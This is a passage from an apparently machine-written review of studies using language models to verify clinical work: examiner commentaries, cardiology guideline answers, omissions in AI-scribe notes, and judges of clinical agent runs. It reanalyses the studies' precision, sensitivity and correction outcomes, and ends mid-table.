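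Automatic transcription can lose more information. For *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026) recorded 240 practice examinations and corrected 26 of the machine transcripts by hand. The word error rate was 7.7%, which is good for this kind of speech, but the software repeatedly got acronyms and medical terms wrong and sometimes assigned words to the wrong speaker when people talked over each other. Such errors can affect marking because a checklist item, such as one about shortness of breath, can depend on a single word.

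Relatively few such cases would change the result. The model matched the experts on 308 more disputed items than the examiner did. Each item on which the experts switched from the model's mark to the examiner's after watching a recording would reduce that lead by two, so 154 switches, or about two for every three students, would erase it.

Other studies suggest that transcripts keep most of what matters for marking. Dhillon and colleagues compared transcript ratings of the dental appointments with earlier video ratings and found an ICC of 0.83. After they removed the non-verbal items from the video scores, both averages were 8.93 out of 15. If transcripts left out a lot of good work, the transcript average should have been lower. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 read only transcripts, whereas the human raters had taken part in the encounters or could watch recordings. Geathers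 and colleagues judged that 26 of the 28 items on a standard interview scale could be scored from text, all except pacing and non-verbal encouragement.

However, these studies mostly concern broad communication ratings, which draw on a whole conversation. Losing one phrase hardly changes such a rating, but it can change the mark for a checklist item. This evidence makes a large transcript effect less likely in Feng's study but does not rule it out.

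There is other evidence that people mark more generously than models. Hirosawa's educators read the same transcripts as the models and still gave much higher ratings, so missing information can't explain the difference. In Gao's study, which shares three authors with Feng's, the faculty gave no student less than 84 out of 100, while the model's scores went down to 77. Faculty marks exceeded the model's by more as scores fell, which contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim that the model was relatively generous to weaker students.

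Examiner leniency probably explains part of Feng's result, but nobody can say how much until experts use video to re-mark a sample of the disputed items.

### Checking an examiner against a record of events

Virtual reality offers evidence that doesn't depend on a transcript of the interview. Rogers, Shiels and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Action Assurance*, studied 91 final-year medical students who treated a sick child in a 12-minute simulation. The students chose actions from menus, and the researchers used the software's logs of these choices to check the examiners.

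Four examiners each watched the same 30 students. They described aloud what they thought each student was doing, then explained their grades while filling in a form. This produced 120 transcribed commentaries. One researcher compared every action the examiners mentioned with a record built from the logs and video, looking for two kinds of mistake:

- An inferential error is a claim that the student did something that is not in the record. One examiner said that a student had requested a lumbar puncture and later marked the student down for it, although the student had never asked for one.
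- A source misattribution has the right action but the wrong person, such as crediting the child with something the carer said.

Of the 120 commentaries, 73 (61%) contained at least one such error. There were 104 errors, 52 of each kind, and 53 of them affected a grade. Yet the examiners' grades agreed well, with a Gwet's AC2 (an agreement statistic related to kappa) of about 0.65 to 0.86.

The researchers then built a system to find these errors automatically. The log records the order of the actions but not whom the student addressed, which can matter clinically. In this scenario, only the carer reports the child's penicillin allergy, but the log entry is the same whoever the student asks.

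A video model first cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and extracts visual features from each. An alignment model then matches the logged actions to the windows. It gives action i and window t a score s(i, t) for how well they fit, and chooses the windows t₁ to t_N that maximise

s(1, t₁) + s(2, t₂) + … + s(N, t_N), with tᵢ ≥ tᵢ₋₁ + 4

Windows start eight frames apart, so the condition keeps the actions in their logged order and separates them by at least 32 frames, or about a second. The alignment model also classifies each action as directed at the child, the carer, the nurse or an object, after excluding impossible pairs such as taking a history from an object. It placed 93.4% of actions within about half a second of the correct start. Its F1 score for identifying these targets, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 99.2%.

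Finally, a language model receives the reconstructed record and the examiner's commentary. It lists each action the examiner claims took place, checks each one against the record, and reports any mismatch, giving a quotation and a reason. A person then decides whether the examiner was wrong.

GPT-5.2 found 76.7% of the errors, and 69.9% of its flags were correct. It found 86.5% of the source misattributions but 66.7% of the inferential errors. Other models were far less useful when given the same record. Kimi-k2-thinking found only 39.8% of the errors, and only 20.5% of DeepSeek-v3.2's flags were correct.

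Rogers and colleagues report 0.44 false alarms per commentary for GPT-5.2, which doesn't quite fit its 69.9% precision. The model found about 80 errors, so that precision implies about 34 false alarms, or 0.28 per commentary. A rate of 0.44 would mean about 53 false alarms and a precision nearer 60%. A reviewer could manage either rate.

The system found every error in 48 of the 73 faulty commentaries. Correcting those 48 would raise the share of commentaries without a factual error from 39.2% to 79.2%, if reviewers accepted every correct flag and rejected every false one. Rogers and colleagues warn that examiners may accept flags that confirm their view and dismiss those that don't.

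### What the errors did to the pass mark

Correcting all 53 grade-affecting errors lowered the marks of 20 of the 30 students and raised those of three. Part of this pattern comes from how the errors are defined, so it is weaker evidence of lenient examiners than it appears. Both kinds of error involve a claim that something happened, so an examiner who overlooks a question that the student did ask makes neither kind. The verifier is also instructed to ignore statements that a student failed to do something, so it can't restore credit that an examiner denied by mistake.

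Generous marking can still harm a student indirectly. The examination set its pass mark by borderline regression, which fits a line relating students' detailed scores to the examiners' overall ratings and takes the score the line predicts for a borderline performance. Undeserved credit for some students can therefore raise the pass mark for everyone.

One student had failed by 4.1 percentage points, with a pass mark of 46.3%. Examiners had wrongly marked down two of this student's actions, and inflated marks for other students had raised the pass mark. Correcting the errors that GPT-5.2 found, including 42 of the 53 that affected grades, lowered the pass mark to 45.1% and left the student 1.3 points short. That was close enough for a human to review the decision. When all 53 were corrected, the student passed by 0.1 points.

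One student with a margin of 0.1 points is weak evidence of how often this happens. The calculation also assumes that each error moved a grade by exactly one step on a three-step scale. But it does show how a factual mistake about one student can affect another student's result.

### When the record is wrong

The verifier checks examiners against a record that is partly a prediction, so the record can be wrong. If the student asked the carer about allergies but the alignment model assigns the question to the child, the verifier will wrongly flag an examiner who describes the event correctly. It will also fail to flag an examiner who made the same mistake as the model.

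Such mistakes should be rare because the alignment model accurately identified whom each student addressed. It also can't invent actions, since it works only with those in the log. The language model receives the record as pairs of actor and action, so small timing errors matter less than a wrong actor.

A gap in the log would be more serious. If the log omitted an action that the examiner had correctly seen, the verifier would flag the examiner. The evaluation would probably count that flag as a success, because the researcher who labelled the examiners' errors relied on the same log. Feng's study had a similar problem because its experts and model used the same transcripts. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how well the system recovered the labelled errors, not how well it agreed with an independent standard.

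When students choose actions from menus, the record is unlikely to miss any because every action is a click. The simulation's maker has since introduced spoken interaction. Checking examiners in spoken sessions would require software that turns speech into a list of actions, which could introduce transcription errors into the record.

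## Re-judging flagged claims in cardiology answers

Clinical guidelines print their thresholds and recommendations, so a verifier can compare an answer with the exact text. Masimov and colleagues studied answers about European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines. People audited every claim that the verifier flagged, and a second model re-judged the same claims. Their data let us calculate the before-and-after count that Kim's radiology study lacked.

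### From question to rewritten answer

Of the 160 questions, 100 describe a patient and ask how a guideline applies, and 60 ask for facts such as thresholds. GPT-5.4 answers each one in six or seven sentences without being given any guideline text. Its prompt forbids hedging because vague wording could hide an error from the verifier.

GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, then splits the answer into single claims. It sets aside statements about the individual patient, which no guideline can confirm. For each remaining claim, a search program finds the five most similar passages in a collection the researchers built by hand from four guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini compares the claim with those passages and marks it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 receives the refuted claims, with a one-sentence reason for each, and rewrites the answer to fix them. The new answer goes through the same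 check, for up to three rounds of correction.

Masimov and colleagues tried four versions of the search. One used long passages and the other three used short ones. Of those three, one searched only the relevant guideline and another searched only the relevant section of it. They ran every question three times with each version, producing 1,920 final answers. On its first reading, the verifier flagged 606 claims and accepted 14,274.

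### Fewer than half the flags were right

The researchers compared each flagged claim with the guidelines and sorted the 606 flags into four groups:

- 284 (47%) were real errors, where the claim contradicted the guideline.
- 235 (39%) were verifier errors, where the claim agreed with the guideline.
- 50 (8%) concerned claims that another source supported and the guidelines did not directly contradict.
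- 37 (6%) concerned claims that followed a different version of the guideline.

It is debatable whether the last group should count as false alarms. According to EMJ's *ESC Congress Update on ESC/EACTS 2025 Valvular Heart Disease Guidelines* (2025), the new valve guideline lowered the age cut-off for replacing an aortic valve through a catheter from 75 to 70. A model that still gave 75 would be repeating a real but outdated recommendation, and a cardiologist would want to know that. If version mismatches count as errors, precision rises from 46.9% to 53.0%. Masimov and colleagues are inconsistent, because they count three version mismatches as genuine errors when they assess the final answers.

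A practising internist reviewed the 62 distinct claims that the auditors considered real errors and moved three of them to another group. The paper describes no such review of the claims labelled as verifier errors, so the internist's review could only lower the number of real errors.

The verifier often flagged the same claim several times, because it checked each first answer under all four searches and similar claims recurred in other runs. The 606 flags covered only 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (37%) were real errors. When all four searches led to a flag, the claim was wrong 56% of the time, compared with 25% when only one or two did.

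Precision was higher in the closest earlier study. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built a similar system, mainly for cancer guidelines, and had people check every claim, flagged or not. Across four sets of questions, 66% to 100% of the flags were right, and the system found 46% to 78% of the false claims. In tuning experiments, adding four worked examples to the verifier's prompts lowered precision from 95% to 61% and raised sensitivity from 44% to 78%. A verifier's precision is therefore partly its developers' choice, and this team preferred to catch more errors.

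### When the system corrects a correct claim

A false alarm in a radiology report costs a reviewer some time. In the cardiology system it triggers a rewrite, with no person in between. GPT-5.4 has instructions to fix the specific problems that the verifier listed, and if a problem does not exist, the fix can create one. Masimov and colleagues traced what happened to each distinct claim:

| Outcome | 59 real errors | 75 correct claims flagged by mistake |
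|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to a more defensible form | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

Correction fixed about two-thirds of the real errors, but it also turned a fifth of the wrongly flagged claims into errors. Weakening a correct claim does less damage than making it wrong, though it can remove the figure the doctor asked for.

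The final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier refuted. Of these, 49 were genuine errors and 27 were false alarms. Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%). Another 26 were original errors that the system had failed to fix, three were version mismatches and three were new errors of other kinds.

In the oncology study, rewriting made 17% of the wrongly flagged facts false in questions from real tumour-board meetings, and none in the other three sets. Vladika and colleagues found that fact-checking improved 50% of whole answers to the tumour-board questions and made 7.5% worse, so correction was clearly worthwhile there. The benefit was less clear on their prostate-cancer questions, where 20% of answers improved and 8% got worse.

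With Masimov and colleagues' system, the error count fell from 284 claims to 49, or about sixfold. They report a reduction "by roughly an order of magnitude", but they compare 284 claims with 32 answers. Even the sixfold figure leaves out any wrong claims that the verifier accepted, including bad rewrites it missed.

### The second judge as a filter

Since wrong flags do this much damage, an obvious remedy is to check each flag before acting on it. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 re-judge all 606 flagged claims, using the same prompt and passages that GPT-4.1-mini had used.

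| Human label | Judge: refuted | Judge: supported | Judge: unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | 234 | 13 | 37 | 284 |
| Verifier error | 113 | 72 | 50 | 235 |
| Supported by another source | 21 | 2 | 27 | 50 |
| Different guideline version | 15 | 8 | 14 | 37 |
| Total | 383 | 95 | 128 | 606 |

The researchers did not use these verdicts to change any answers, but the table shows the effect of a strict filter. Keeping only the 383 flags that the judge also refuted would raise precision from 46.9% (284/606) to 61.1% (234/383). The filter would lose 50 real errors, and 113 of the 235 verifier errors would remain.

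A more lenient filter would drop a flag only when the judge found the claim supported. That would remove 95 flags, only 13 of which marked real errors.

| Rule | Flags kept | Real errors kept | Verifier errors kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every flag | 606 | 284 | 235 | 46.9% |
| Drop those the judge found supported | 511 | 271 | 163 | 53.0% |
| Keep only those the judge refuted | 383 | 234 | 113 | 61.1% |

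The strict filter has the best precision, but readers care more about how many errors remain in the answers, which can be roughly estimated from the correction outcomes. Correction fixed 64% of real errors, so dropping the flags on 50 real errors, as the strict filter does, would leave about 32 that would otherwise have been fixed. Correction also introduced errors into 20% of the correct claims that were wrongly flagged, so dropping 122 of those flags would prevent about 24 new errors. Overall, the strict filter would leave the answers slightly worse than no filter. The lenient filter would leave them slightly better, because it would give up about 8 corrections and prevent about 14 new errors.

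These margins are small, and the rates come from distinct claims, not individual flags. Errors the judge misses may also be harder to fix than average. Still, the estimate of 24 is close to a figure in the paper, which reports that the judge would not have flagged 20 of 44 instances of harm from correction.

The biggest uncertainty is the 113 flags that both models refuted and the auditors labelled as verifier errors. If the auditors were right, the two models made the same mistake 113 times. If some of the labels are wrong, the filter's precision is higher than measured. The strict filter's precision would be 91% if all 113 were real errors. A cardiologist could settle this by reviewing those flags without seeing the labels.

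The judge, GPT-5.4, was also only partly independent. It had written the answers, so it could easily find its own mistakes plausible, as it may have done with the 13 real errors it marked as supported. It also saw only the five passages the verifier had seen, so when the search missed the relevant passage, neither model could find the contradiction. That may explain many of the 37 real errors the judge called unverifiable, since the auditors could consult the whole collection.

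Using models from different companies does not remove the trade-off. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in notes from AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. They gave 5,898 suspected errors to a panel of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with instructions to reject any that they could defensibly refute. The panel kept 618. Two clinicians, reviewing separate samples blind, upheld 32 of the 33 kept items in those samples, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected items to be genuine failures. Fox and colleagues had picked the 13 from rejections that the panel had rated important, so they don't represent all the rejections, but they do show that the panel achieved its high precision by discarding real errors.

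Fox and colleagues also re-reviewed 1,295 of the suspected errors, changing only the instruction from strict to lenient. The share of them kept rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. GPT-5.4 judged the cardiology flags under a single instruction, so its 61.1% precision could have been very different with another prompt.

### Errors that the verifier accepted

To estimate how many errors the verifier had accepted, Masimov and colleagues took 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had marked as supported and had GPT-5.4 judge them again. GPT-5.4 disputed 11. The internist reviewed the 11 disputed claims and 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 were wrong, as were two of the 89.

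Five errors in 100 claims suggests a rate of 5%, but that is too high. Disputed claims made up 11% of the internist's sample and only 3.7% of the original 300. Weighting each group by its true share gives:

(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 2.2% + 1.0% = 3.2%

Masimov and colleagues use "miss rate" to mean the share of accepted claims that are wrong, not the share of errors that the verifier missed.

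All five errors were small departures from the guideline. Two answers put the threshold for atrial high-rate episodes (bursts of fast beating in the heart's upper chambers recorded by an implanted device) at 175 beats per minute, but ESC (2024) sets it at 170. Older definitions often used 175, so the model had probably learned an outdated figure. Another answer said the guideline recommends a treatment that it only says doctors "should consider". Masimov and colleagues think a simple program comparing numbers and recommendation wording would have caught four of the five.

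A rate of 3.2% across 14,274 accepted claims implies about 452 undetected errors, more than the 284 that the verifier caught. On that estimate, the verifier's sensitivity was only 39%.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on so few errors. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 0.7% to 6.7%, which corresponds to 95 to 963 undetected errors and a sensitivity between 23% and 75%. Finding one more error among the 89 claims would have added about 155 to the estimated total. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show the same problem in medical screening. In their example of 500 patients, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 who had a biopsy despite a normal scan raises the estimated sensitivity from 77% to 87%.

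The sample has other limitations. A single internist judged every claim, and two of the five errors were the same mistake in different answers. The sample contained only claims marked as supported, so nobody checked the claims marked as unverifiable, which also go into the final answer.

Even so, the sample suggests that the headline error rate is too low. Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 1.7% of final answers, but they count only claims that the verifier still refuted. An answer contains about seven accepted claims. If 3.2% of these are wrong and the errors fall at random, about one answer in five contains at least one error. At the bottom of the confidence interval, the figure would be about one in 20.

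The verifier's flag count is also a poor guide to how many errors the answers contained. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that counting a model judge's verdicts gives an unbiased rate only if the judge is perfect. Here the verifier raised 606 flags, twice the number of errors it caught but probably fewer than the number of errors made, which was about 736 if the estimate of 452 is right.

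### Sending disagreements to a person

The judge's disagreements are more useful for choosing which claims a person should review. Among accepted claims, 3 of the 11 it disputed were wrong (27.3%), compared with 2 of the other 89 (2.2%). With so few errors, the true rates could be anywhere from about 10% to 57% for disputed claims and from 0.6% to 8% for the rest. But if the two error rates were equal, a gap this wide would appear in only about one in 100 samples.

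If the judge checked all 14,274 accepted claims, it would dispute about 520. A reviewer who read those would find about 140 errors, or one in every four claims. The undisputed claims would have only one error in every 45, but there are so many of them that they would contain about 310 errors, two-thirds of the total.

A reviewer could also rule on the 223 flags that the judge did not confirm. The strict filter discards them all, including 50 real errors. If the reviewer always ruled correctly, the system would keep those 50 and drop the other 173. Its precision would be 66%, because the 149 unjustified flags that both models agreed on would remain.

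In total, this would mean reviewing about 750 claims for 1,920 answers, or about two for every five answers. The 906 judgements by GPT-5.4 cost $6.34, so judging every claim would add about five cents to an answer that now costs less than two cents. A clinician's time would cost far more. A chatbot that replies immediately may have no clinician available, but it could still withhold a disputed claim or show the guideline passage beside it.

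### Three runs instead of one

Masimov and colleagues also recommend running the system three times. A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 known errors, depending on the search version. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. With every search version, more than half of the caught errors appeared in only one of the three runs.

These percentages cover only errors that the verifier flagged in at least one run. Errors it never flagged aren't among the 59, so true sensitivity must be lower. For the same reason, the fact that the four searches together caught all 59 is not evidence of how well they work.

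The gain is also hard to interpret, because each run seems to have started with a newly written answer. The paper describes one initial answer per question and run, and the researchers needed matching software to recognise the same claim across runs. If an error appeared only in the second run, the verifier may have missed it in the others, or the other answers may not have contained it. In the latter case, the extra runs would not help someone who had received the first answer.

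In a study outside medicine, *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had GPT-5.4 screen the same 1,131 research abstracts twice under the same conditions. The runs disagreed on 94 abstracts (8.3%). Each found about 83% of the relevant studies, and together they found 87.3%. The much larger gain in cardiology probably came partly from changes in the answers, although a third screening run might have found a few more studies, and a higher starting point leaves less room to improve. Figalová and colleagues counted only relevant studies that at least one screening had passed on for full reading, so their percentages are also probably too high.

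Acting on every flag from every run also produces more false alarms. Masimov and colleagues tested a stricter rule that kept a claim only if at least three of the four searches had led to a flag. It caught 64% of the known errors, and 51% of the claims it kept were real errors, compared with 37% of all the distinct claims flagged. When Vladika and colleagues combined several verdicts from the same model on each fact, sensitivity fell slightly, so they left the step out of their final system.

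## Missing facts in clinical notes and missing steps in clinical tasks

The cardiology verifier could check only the claims in an answer. If an answer left out a dangerous drug interaction, there was no claim to compare with the guideline. Omissions in clinical notes are hard to catch for the same reason. A judge can check a false "no known allergies" against the transcript, but if the note doesn't mention allergies at all, there is no statement to check. The judge has to find in the transcript that the patient reacts to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and then notice that the note leaves this out.

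Three published audits cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in notes drafted by AI scribes. The paper, from August 2026, tests whether model judges can find these omissions. Its lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, a company that builds commercial tools for evaluating AI, and the paper recommends a remedy that the team designed itself. The team released its prompts and the judges' verdicts, so outsiders can check the scoring.

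### Notes with one known error

Researchers usually test a scribe by comparing its note with a clinician's. Fox's team had a model check 98 clinician-written notes against their transcripts, and it found at least one material discrepancy in every note, so the team built its own answer key. A model listed the facts in each transcript, and three model critics audited the list. The clinician's note was then repaired until it covered the important facts.

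The main test used 112 clean notes. The researchers then made flawed copies, removing one fact from 293 and adding or altering one in 202. Each flawed copy differs from its clean original only in that edit.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace passed a check by two models. The test set therefore has three kinds of omission. The fact is gone from 150 notes, a fragment of it remains in 86, and it still appears in full elsewhere in the other 57.

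### Paired discrimination

The main measure is paired discrimination, which asks whether a judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin. If it does so in a share W of the pairs and gives equal scores in a share T, then:

paired discrimination = W + T/2

A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The researchers tested eight judge designs, all using GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. The designs combine three choices: whether the judge checks only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether it gives a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and whether it answers once or eight times.

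On added or altered facts, the eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94. On omissions they scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Four of them show the pattern:

| Judge design | Added or altered facts (paired) | Omissions (paired) | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
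| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination is a best case, since a hospital has no clean version of a note to compare it with. The last two columns give the results when a judge sees one note and must decide whether to flag it. None of the eight designs flagged notes with omissions much more often than clean ones.

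### Moving the threshold

We can think of a judge as giving each note a suspicion score and flagging the notes that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad notes but also raises more false alarms. A better judge gives bad notes higher scores than good ones, and changing the threshold can't achieve that because it doesn't change the scores.

Asking the yes/no judge to check completeness as well mostly lowered its threshold for flagging any note. It flagged four times as many notes with omissions, but also three and a half times as many clean notes. The researchers repeated the comparison on MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled wrong statements. None of those errors is an omission, yet the instruction to check completeness raised the share of faulty texts flagged from 88% to 97% and the share of correct texts flagged from 53% to 73%.

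One change of wording worked better. The prompt for a judge that Composo uses in production included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line didn't help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. The judge still missed about three-quarters of the notes with omissions.

Taking a vote over eight answers from the scoring judge, instead of using one, raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.585 to 0.634. With one answer, the judge ranked 27% of pairs correctly and 10% incorrectly, and tied the rest. With eight, it ranked 43% correctly and 16% incorrectly. Among the pairs it did not tie, it was right about 73% of the time in both cases, so the extra votes broke ties without making its rankings of those pairs more accurate.

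The team also tried GEPA, a program that has one model study a judge's mistakes and rewrite the judge's prompt, then keeps the rewrites that score better. In one search, the best rewrite raised paired discrimination from 0.79 to 0.84 on the 20 consultations used to select it. On 47 others it scored 0.78, slightly below the original prompt's 0.80. Another search gained 0.004 on the same 47 consultations, but repeated runs of one unchanged prompt varied by more than 0.1 on them.

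These searches were handicapped because every candidate prompt ran without reasoning and with a short limit on the answer. The winning prompt from an earlier search instructed the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one, but the judge had no room to do so. When the researchers used the same prompt and gave the judge room to reason, paired discrimination rose from 0.55 to 0.67. Prompt optimisation therefore failed under tight limits, and nobody has tested it without them.

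*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbot answers, supports the main finding. Three models judged whether answers to patients' questions left out important information. The AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a randomly chosen complete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. On one rubric, a more probing prompt with worked examples raised the share of incomplete answers that Llama 3.3 caught from 27% to 68%, but the AUC barely changed, going from 0.65 to 0.64.

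DeLucia and colleagues write that the AUC stayed flat in all cases, but on another rubric the same change raised Llama's from 0.53 to 0.63. Their larger dataset also relied on GPT-4.1 to apply the clinicians' criteria. Even when a model judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time, a weakness that scores alone don't show. In one case, the clinician faulted the answer for not warning about weights that could drop on a pregnant patient's abdomen, while the model cited a missing warning about pre-eclampsia.

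### Listing the facts first

The remedy in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with many small questions about whether the note contains a particular fact. The full pipeline has five steps:

1. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per note.
2. GPT-5.5 removes duplicated or unsupported facts and grades the others as critical, supporting or peripheral.
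3. GPT-5.4 receives the note and the list, without the grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. GPT-5.5 looks again for each fact marked absent. It can restore one only by quoting the note, and a program confirms that the quotation is there.
5. The system flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

In the last step, the rule about critical facts catches more notes with omissions than a threshold on the share of facts that the note covers. On a subset of 131 notes with omissions, the rule caught 20.6% and the threshold caught 7.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact among 38 barely changes the share of facts covered, which averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with omissions.

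Separate verdicts on each fact also help more than the list of facts alone. On that subset, an ordinary scoring judge had a paired discrimination of 0.57 on omissions. Adding the list to its prompt, but still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.63. A simpler pipeline that gave a verdict on each fact reached 0.79.

Step 4 is a second pass over flags, like the one in Kim's radiology pipeline, but here the researchers counted what it changed. It restored 79 of 299 facts marked absent, about a quarter. It accounted for about a third of the cost of checking each note and made almost no difference to which notes the system caught. With a threshold on the average score, the pipeline detected 18.3% of notes with omissions with this step and 17.6% without it. The paper doesn't give the same comparison for the rule about critical facts, where correcting a fact wrongly marked absent could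 matter more.

### The pipeline and the single prompt

The second version of the remedy uses the optimised prompt described above and allows GPT-5.4 to reason. The prompt tells the model to make a mental inventory of the facts, check the note for each one, and give a score out of 10. The researchers ran it three times per note and flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two runs.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
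|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 72 of 293 (24.6%) | 108 of 293 (36.9%) |
| Clean notes flagged | 3 of 112 (2.7%) | 7 of 112 (6.2%) |
| Critical omissions flagged | 60 of 151 (39.7%) | 89 of 151 (58.9%) |
| Added or altered facts (paired) | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| What a reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

If 300 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, at these rates the pipeline would correctly flag 74 notes and raise 19 false alarms. The single prompt would correctly flag 111 and raise 43 false alarms. Either would be useful, but the pipeline would miss 226 incomplete notes and the prompt would miss 189. The pipeline also needs another judge to catch invented facts, since adding an invented fact to a note doesn't remove any listed fact.

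The paper reports a cost of 45 cents a note for the pipeline and about 5 cents for one run of the single prompt. The 36.9% result needs three runs, so it costs about 14 cents, roughly a third as much as the pipeline. One run catches slightly more omissions, with false alarms between 6% and 10%.

Listing facts may not be what makes the single prompt work. A plain scoring prompt given the same room to reason had almost the same paired discrimination (0.670 against 0.669). The optimised prompt's practical advantage was that it gave nearly every clean note a perfect 10, which made a simple threshold possible. The study didn't test whether the plain prompt would do the same.

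The results also depend on the judge. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can't run with reasoning fully off, a single run of a plain scoring prompt caught about 20% of notes with omissions and flagged between 1% and 4% of clean notes. That is close to the pipeline's result with GPT-5.4. Gemini was still much better at finding added or altered facts (0.96) than omissions (0.68), so this gap is not limited to one model. But the claim that ordinary judges are useless on single notes applies to GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

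### Real notes

The test involves some circularity because Claude Opus 5 listed facts for both the benchmark and the pipeline, and the team had repaired the clean notes to include the facts on such a list. A pipeline that looks for those facts should therefore raise few false alarms on those notes. A rival method partly addresses this concern. It had its own prompts, used GPT-5.4 to list the facts, and separated the pairs about as well as the simpler pipeline did.

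For a harder test, the researchers used 261 notes by three commercial scribes from their companion study, *One note in three*. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of the notes and found nothing wrong in the other 174. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively.

Some of those false alarms may have been correct, because the 174 notes were clean only by the companion study's standard. When the researchers varied that standard, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%. Still, the original thresholds don't carry over to real notes. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on these notes, it caught 32.2% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, compared with 29.9% and 9.8% for the best of the eight ordinary judges. The remedy's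 advantage here is mainly fewer false alarms, and the paper gives no usable threshold for the pipeline on real notes.

The pipeline gives useful explanations. In 34 of the 45 flagged notes with a verified omission, the flag named the same missing fact as the panel, judging by overlap in wording. A reviewer can check a flag such as "clindamycin allergy not recorded" in seconds.

### The physician's ten rulings

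The pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed on 35 notes in the held-out test. Fox, a physician, reviewed ten of them and decided whether each contained a particular fact, without knowing which system had given which answer or whether anyone had edited the note. Fox agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. In six of the ten notes, the researchers had deliberately removed the fact in question, so the ruling confirmed an answer they already had. Two more notes contained a different planted error, and the ordinary judge may have been right to flag them. Of the remaining two, one was an unedited note that the ordinary judge had flagged in one of three runs, although the fact was there. The other was a clean note that the pipeline had flagged because it didn't give the patient's age. Fox agreed that the age was missing but didn't consider it critical,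 so the flag still counts as a false alarm.

Fox also graded ten facts whose absence had triggered a flag. On blind review, Fox called only one critical. After seeing the model's grade and reasoning, Fox accepted six. The paper attributes the change to context that Fox had overlooked in a quick first reading. That is plausible, but a persuasive explanation could have the same effect. Fox did consider all ten facts important enough to include in the note.

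### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both versions fail when a note omits the main statement of a fact but still mentions the fact elsewhere. For example, the examination section might omit an abnormal finding that the doctor's impression still mentions. The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. The single prompt caught four (7.0%), which is about its false-alarm rate on clean notes.

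The instructions make this result less surprising. Under the simpler pipeline's prompt, a fact counts as present even if it appears "in an unexpected section of the note". Under the single prompt, the judge should not penalise a note for recording a fact only once. A judge that follows these instructions should pass most of the 57 notes.

Whether it should pass them is a clinical question. Someone who reads the whole note will find the fact, but a doctor who looks only at the examination section may conclude that the examination was normal. In 55 of the 61 such pairs the team built, the surviving statement was under a different heading. The paper suggests checking each section separately, which would treat the fact as misplaced rather than missing. Nobody has tested this yet.

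### Missing steps in clinical tasks

AI agents now carry out tasks in electronic health records, such as looking up a patient's potassium level and ordering a replacement dose. An agent that orders the right dose without looking up the level has skipped a safety step, but its final answer can still look correct.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether judges detect such mistakes. The study used MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with 300 tasks written by physicians, and added 15 medication tasks. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs, 137 produced by agents and the rest by scripts. Every run had passed both the benchmark's own grader, which has the right answers, and a stricter rule-based check of the steps. Ghafouri then made 416 copies with one error each and had six open-weight models judge them.

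| Inserted error | Runs | Caught by the benchmark's grader | Caught by the rule-based checker | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
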